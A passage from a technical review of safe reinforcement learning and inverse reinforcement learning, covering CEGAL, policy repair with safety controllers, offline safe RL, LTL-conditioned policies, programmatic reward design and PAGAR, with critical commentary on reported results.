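Adding agents has the same effect. Zhao (2022), in *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning*, a master's project at Imperial College London, extended CEGAL to two agents in a grid. A 16 by 16 grid has 65,536 joint states, and one round took about 1.8 hours, including 40 minutes for the PRISM check. On the 8 by 8 grid, the agents' risks fell from 92% and 87% to 34% and 26%. Neither agent met the 25% threshold, though Zhao presents the result as a success. A correct implementation of CEGAL could not have returned these policies, and Zhao does not explain the discrepancy. The agents did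 not interact, so a separate 64-state model for each would have been enough.

Ji and Filieri keep the model small by building it from the agent's own experience and merging states that are alike for safety purposes. In one grid, this reduced 3,200 states to 30. When violations become too frequent, their program generates counterexamples and turns them into small simulated environments, where the agent practises and receives a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. In that grid, 57.2% of training episodes were safe, compared with 29.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning. This approach needs no prior model or safe starting policy, but the agent must enter unsafe states to discover them. The agent also receives its reward from the environment, so the approach does not address inferring a reward from an expert.

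### Features, rewards and rules

CEGAL can only propose policies that are optimal for some weighted sum of the given features, so it would miss any safe and capable policy that is optimal for no such sum. Zhou and Li used 30 features for cart-pole and 20 for mountain-car, mostly spread evenly over the state space, and did not test how the results depend on the choice of features. They returned to several of these limits in later work.

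The designer must also write down what counts as unsafe, and may leave something out. In mountain-car the formula forbids speeding but does not require the car to reach the hilltop, so a car that stays in the valley satisfies it. A PCTL formula can include both requirements. Gross required a simulated taxi to complete two jobs and, before completing them, never to carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. A similar formula for mountain-car would have ruled out the policy that never reaches the hilltop, though it would also have ruled out the initial policy.

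Other researchers use inverse constraint learning to infer the constraint itself from demonstrations, usually with the reward already known. CEGAL does the reverse, inferring the reward under a given constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) alternates between training a policy to maximise the reward under the current constraint and updating the constraint to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. The learner's own attempts thus provide the negative examples, much as in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment. If the learner takes a higher-reward shortcut that the expert avoided, the shortcut is probably forbidden. This inference depends on knowing the reward, because the expert might also avoid a permitted shortcut that offers nothing to gain.

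*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) also assumes visible rewards and scores each action by combining expected reward with estimated safety. It allows some potentially unsafe steps for higher rewards, so the result has no fixed limit on risk. *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025) infers constraints as logical rules and decision trees, including rules for traffic lights and for giving way to the right at junctions. An engineer could read and correct such rules before giving them to a model checker, which is harder with a constraint stored in a neural network.

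A written rule can become part of the training objective when there is no model of the environment. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues train a transformer on recorded behaviour with a weighted sum of two losses, one for departing from the data and one for breaking the rule. The weight plays a role similar to that of k in CEGAL. Their policies obeyed the rules more often, but the method has no model checker to reject a policy that still breaks them too often.

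CEGAL needs a safe policy to start from, but this is a mild requirement because PRISM-games can supply one whenever the model allows it. Whether falling back on that policy is acceptable in practice is a harder question. Letting a pole drop or leaving a car in a valley does no harm in a simulator, but a vehicle already moving at speed may have no equally harmless way to abandon its task.

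## The authors' later work on safe policies and learned rewards

Zhou, Li and their co-authors later wrote several papers, some about safe policies and others about learned rewards. The first starts from the idea that a separate controller can supply a safe action at each step when a moving vehicle has no harmless policy to fall back on. The authors do not present these papers as one programme, and most keep only a small part of the 2018 method.

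### Repairing a policy with a safety controller

In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), Zhou, Gao and colleagues start from a neural-network policy that performs well but is sometimes unsafe. They can adjust its weights but don't have its training data or training objective. They pair it with a safety controller, which has a model of how the system moves.

At each step, the controller simulates the policy for a fixed number of steps ahead. If the simulated path is safe, the controller applies the policy's action. If not, it looks for a safe sequence of actions that begins with the policy's action, and applies that action if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for any safe sequence and applies the first action in it. If that search also fails, the model predicts that a violation is unavoidable, but there may still be time for a more drastic response.

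This arrangement is slow and can make the car swerve as control passes between the network and the controller. In a driving test, the network chose an action in 0.0003 seconds, but the controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its planning problem. The car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds, so the controller was 13 times too slow for a real road. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the controller's interventions to retrain the network, so that the controller rarely has to intervene.

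Their simpler algorithm, naive repair, runs the policy and controller together, records every state and the action taken there, and trains the network to copy those actions. It repeats this until the controller no longer intervenes. The network becomes safer but also picks up the controller's cautious habits. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the extra cost of the interventions over a run of H steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1:

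extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that the controller intervenes at least once, twice and three times. The authors conclude that the extra cost can grow with the square of H. This overstates the danger, because a run of 100 steps cannot cost much more than 100 in total, but the bound's last term alone reaches 99 when ε₃ is 0.02. The bound is informative only when repeated interventions are rare.

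The second algorithm, minimally deviating repair, starts from the safe runs of the naively repaired policy. It slightly shifts the states and actions in those runs to bring the actions closer to what the original policy would have done, while keeping the runs safe. It then trains the network on the altered runs. Since this training can make the network unsafe again, the algorithm reapplies naive repair and repeats the cycle until the policy stops getting closer to the original. If a round of naive repair fails, the algorithm returns the last successfully repaired policy, much as CEGAL returns a member of its safe set.

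Zhou and colleagues tested both algorithms on a version of mountain-car in which the car must not exceed a speed of 0.02 when it reaches the hilltop. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average and arrived too fast. Both repairs produced safe policies. The naive one took 89.3 steps and the minimal one took 84.9, so minimal repair added only one fifth as many steps as naive repair.

The driving test used CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The network had learned from a person driving at 8 metres per second in the middle of the lane. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a roundabout with a frictionless patch of road, and required the car to return to its lane within 5 seconds of leaving it. The safety controller had only an approximate model of the car.

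| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from mid-lane (m) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, normal road | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original, slippery patch | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Under the original policy, the car skidded out of its lane and stayed out. Both repaired policies brought it back without help, but the naively repaired one slowed it almost to a crawl on the way. When Zhou and colleagues removed the slippery patch, the naively repaired policy also steered the car across the inner edge of the lane, apparently because it had learned to turn inwards at that spot whether or not the car was skidding. The minimally repaired policy kept the car in its lane. A repair can therefore introduce a fault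 in conditions that the original policy handled well, which is a good reason to change the policy as little as possible.

Like CEGAL, policy repair combines imitation with a separate safety requirement, but the learner now imitates an earlier version of its own policy. It drops the inferred reward, the probability threshold and the model checker, and so loses CEGAL's formal guarantee. Naive repair accepts a policy once the controller has not intervened in a batch of sampled runs, 20 in mountain-car and 10 in the driving test. At 95% confidence, 20 safe runs in a row rule out only violation rates above about 14%.

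### Learning from recorded data

CEGAL and policy repair both need a model of the environment. Zijian Guo, a doctoral student in Li's laboratory, led two papers on learning a safe policy from a fixed set of recorded runs, without a model or any further trials in the environment.

*Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which Zhou lists as accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, builds on the decision transformer. This network learns from recorded runs to predict the next action, given the recent states and actions and the total reward still to come. Once the network is trained, the user enters a high reward, and it chooses the kind of actions that led to such rewards in the data.

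Guo, Zhou and Li also let the user specify the degree to which a run should satisfy a formula in signal temporal logic. A run satisfies or violates such a formula by a margin. If speed must always stay below 30 and a run has speeds of 22, 27 and 25, the gaps are 8, 3 and 5, and the margin for the whole run is the smallest gap, 3. A run whose top speed is 34 has a margin of −4. The user can ask for a high reward together with a positive margin. On DSRL, a standard collection of datasets for this problem, the method learned safer and higher-reward policies than earlier methods, and runs tended to have a larger margin when the user asked for one.

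*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a cost limit instead of a formula. Each unsafe step in the data has a cost, and the limit applies to the expected total. The limit is an input to the policy network and to the networks that estimate future reward and cost, so one trained policy can work with many limits. The method also learns which states and actions go with which limits in the data, and uses this to keep the policy away from actions the data does not cover. It also outperformed earlier methods on DSRL. Boston University's *Recent News* page lists the paper as accepted at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in 2025.

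Both papers address a problem Zhou and Li raised in 2018, which is that people may change the safety threshold after learning. CEGAL has to run a new search for each threshold, whereas these policies only need the new number as input. But a policy may not meet the requested threshold, and no checker rejects it if it doesn't. If a user asks for a combination of reward and safety that no recorded run achieved, the network also has to extrapolate.

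A cost limit is also a different kind of requirement from CEGAL's. If every unsafe step costs 1 and the expected total is at most d, the probability of any unsafe step is at most d, by Markov's inequality. A limit of 0.05 would therefore keep that probability at or below 5%, but a limit of 10 doesn't restrict it, since a policy could take ten unsafe steps in every run and still meet the limit.

### One policy for many formulas

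The laboratory's more recent papers on safe policies, which Zhou did not co-write, seek policies that can satisfy formulas the learner has never seen. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which can require a robot to visit places in a certain order or to keep returning to one place forever. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, whereas CEGAL's PCTL formula limits the probability of a bad run.

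Their program, GenZ-LTL, turns a formula into an automaton (a diagram of the stages in the task) and reads off one subgoal at a time. For the instruction "do not enter green until you have entered blue, then enter yellow", the first subgoal is to reach blue while avoiding green, and the second is to reach yellow. The policy is trained on random subgoals of this kind, never on whole formulas, so it can treat a long or unfamiliar formula as a new sequence of familiar subgoals.

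GenZ-LTL also simplifies the policy's observations. A robot might have one distance reading per colour in each direction. For each subgoal, GenZ-LTL keeps the readings for the target colour and merges those for all the forbidden colours by taking the shortest distance in each direction. The policy therefore receives only the distances to what it should reach and what it should avoid, and doesn't have to learn every combination of colours.

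The part to avoid enters training as a constraint on the worst moment of the run:

V(s) = max over t of h(sₜ) ≤ 0, starting from s

The value of h is positive in a forbidden state. With an ordinary sum of rewards, many good steps can make up for one violation, but they cannot lower a maximum. Guo and colleagues call this a hard constraint because a single violation can make the formula impossible to satisfy. But the training algorithm enforces it with an adjustable penalty, so the trained policy can still violate it.

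Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL on four groups of formulas, 16 in total, with two groups in a grid of letters and two in a continuous world of coloured zones. Its average success rate was 95% to 99% across the groups, and its average violation rate was at most 1%. The best of four other methods had an average success rate of 82% to 94%. The researchers approximated tasks with no end by making runs ten times as long as in training. On these tasks in the coloured zones, GenZ-LTL violated the safety rule in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 40% for the two other methods tested. Each figure averages five separately trained policies over 100 runs each.

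The program tackles subgoals greedily, so it can fail on a feasible task by completing one subgoal in a way that makes the next one impossible. If a subgoal takes too long, the program switches to an alternative, but it cannot undo its earlier actions.

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) then built *SpecRLBench*, a wider test with 19 environments, including some with legged robots, a robot arm, moving zones or several robots at once. They compared GenZ-LTL with the same four competing methods. In the coloured zones, the success rate of LTL2Action, which takes the whole formula as input, fell from 58% on familiar kinds of formula to 4% on new ones. RAD-embeddings, which uses a compressed form of the automaton, fell from 92% to 69%, and GenZ-LTL from 98% to 96%. With several robots, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69% to 80% of runs, although it had trained with only one robot.

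The same group designed the benchmark and the method that did best on it, so results from other laboratories would be useful. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that coloured zones are far from real applications and that all five methods may fail on harder formulas. Like CEGAL, this work centres on formal specifications, but it uses no expert demonstrations and replaces the model checker with sampled runs. Boston University also reports that the group had a paper on safe learning for several agents accepted at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025.

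### Rewards written as programs

Zhou and Li pursued the other half of CEGAL, inferring a reward from an expert, in separate papers. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), they note that their 2018 method is restricted to rewards that are weighted sums of state features, and they replace the sum with a short program. A person writes the program with holes in it and the computer fills them, as in the program synthesis that inspired CEGAL.

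In one of their tasks, an agent that can see only part of a grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. The environment normally gives a reward only at the goal. In the program, a person lists the events that matter, such as picking up the key, dropping it or unlocking the door, and leaves the size of each reward as a hole. The program can also base rewards on earlier events in the run. For example, it can penalise dropping the key only if the door is still locked, or make the penalty for closing the door depend on how often the agent has closed it.

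If the holes are filled so that picking up the key earns a reward of 1 and dropping it earns −0.5, the agent gains 0.5 each time it does both, and it may repeat this forever without going near the door. The designer can prevent this with a constraint, such as requiring the two rewards to add up to at most zero. Another constraint in the paper makes the reward for reaching the goal at least as large as any other.

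The algorithm then learns the numbers from the demonstrations. It keeps a probability distribution over ways to fill the holes and trains an agent on the most likely version of the program. A second network learns to distinguish the expert's runs from the agent's. The algorithm shifts the distribution towards programs whose best runs this network misclassifies as the expert's. During training, it also penalizes programs that break the constraints.

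These constraints apply to the reward and do not limit what the agent does. Suppose reaching the goal adds 20 to the reward, each step subtracts 1 and entering an unsafe cell subtracts 20. This satisfies a rule that the penalty for the hazard must be at least as large as the reward for the goal. A shortcut takes 5 steps and has a 30% chance of passing through the unsafe cell, and a safe detour takes 12 steps. The shortcut's expected reward is 20 − 5 − 0.3 × 20 = 9, and the detour's is 20 − 12 = 8. The best policy for this reward therefore takes the shortcut, with a 30% chance of entering the unsafe cell. CEGAL would reject that policy at any threshold below 30%, but the newer algorithm has no step that could reject it.

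Zhou and Li measured how quickly agents learned and how well the rewards transferred. With ten demonstrations of the locked-door task, their method trained a successful agent with less practice than training on the environment's own reward required, while agents trained with two standard imitation methods earned almost no reward. One demonstration worked about as well as ten. In the hardest task, a maze with blocked doors and hidden keys, six demonstrations were enough, but performance dropped sharply with fewer. Rewards learned in small grids also helped train agents in larger ones, including from a two-room maze to one with nine rooms.

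The comparison with standard imitation is uneven because the other methods did not have a program written by a person. A fairer control is to keep the program and fill its holes with random numbers that satisfy the constraints. In one task, agents trained on such rewards needed even more practice than agents trained on the environment's own reward, so the demonstrations do contribute. When Zhou and Li removed the constraints in the locked-door task, the method still worked but learned more slowly.

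*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, which Zhou and Li published at ICML in 2022, uses a reward machine in place of a program. A reward machine is a diagram of the stages of a task, with a reward on each arrow between stages. In the symbolic version, a person draws the diagram and writes a condition on each arrow, and the unknown rewards are inferred from demonstrations. The learned machines sped up training and carried over to other layouts of the same task. Like the programs, they influence what the agent pursues but don't limit its risk.

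### Training against many candidate rewards

Programs and diagrams help only when someone knows the structure of the task. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) list CEGAL among the methods that need information beyond the demonstrations, and propose a method that needs only the demonstrations. They start from the observation that many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and the one that fits best may still not capture what the task requires.

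They define a task by which policies are acceptable. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. Since the learner does not know which rewards are aligned, their method, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), keeps a whole set of candidates. A reward belongs to the set if the best policy under it beats the expert by no more than a chosen amount. PAGAR then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

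min over π of max over r of [ max over π′ of U_r(π′) − U_r(π) ]

U_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward r, and the regret in brackets is how far π falls short of the best policy for that reward. Suppose there are two candidate rewards and three policies, and the expert takes the careful route:

| Policy | Score under r₁ | Score under r₂ | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 9 | 8 | 2 |
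| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Long detour | 3 | 10 | 7 |

The expert is 1 point short of the best score under r₁ and 2 points short under r₂, so ordinary IRL selects r₁ and then learns the shortcut. The shortcut is a bad mistake if r₂ matches the task. PAGAR chooses the careful route, which is good under both rewards, though not the best under either.

In practice, PAGAR trains three networks in turn. The antagonist learns the best policy it can for the current reward. The protagonist, which is the policy PAGAR returns, learns from the same reward and partly from the antagonist's runs. The third network represents the reward, and it is trained to widen the gap between the two policies, with a penalty if it no longer fits the demonstrations well enough.

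Zhou and Li prove that this gives an acceptable policy if the candidate set contains an aligned reward, aligned rewards clearly separate good policies from bad ones, and some policy close to the demonstrations does reasonably well under every candidate. They expect these conditions to hold more often in tasks that either succeed or fail, such as reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard. But a designer who does not know which rewards are aligned cannot check the conditions, and has to set the size of the candidate set by trial and error.

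In two grid tasks, PAGAR needed less practice to learn good policies than the standard methods it extended, whether it had ten demonstrations or one. It also outperformed them when the demonstrations came from a simpler maze than the one the agent had to learn in. On four simulated robots that learned from recorded data, adding PAGAR to an existing method, RECOIL, raised the average score on three and left the fourth unchanged. The largest gain was from 80.8 to 92.9. These scores measure task performance, not the probability of harm.

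PAGAR might still have helped in the grid world where apprenticeship learning failed in 2018. The demonstrations never entered an unsafe cell, so a reward that penalises unsafe cells can fit the demonstrations as well as one that does not. If the candidate set contains such a reward, a policy that enters unsafe cells has high regret under it, and training pushes the policy away from those cells. But the set could also contain rewards that penalise harmless cells the expert never visited, and the demonstrations alone are not enough to distinguish these cells from the unsafe ones. The policy might avoid both, and the designer would still need a model checker to find out whether its risk was below 5%.
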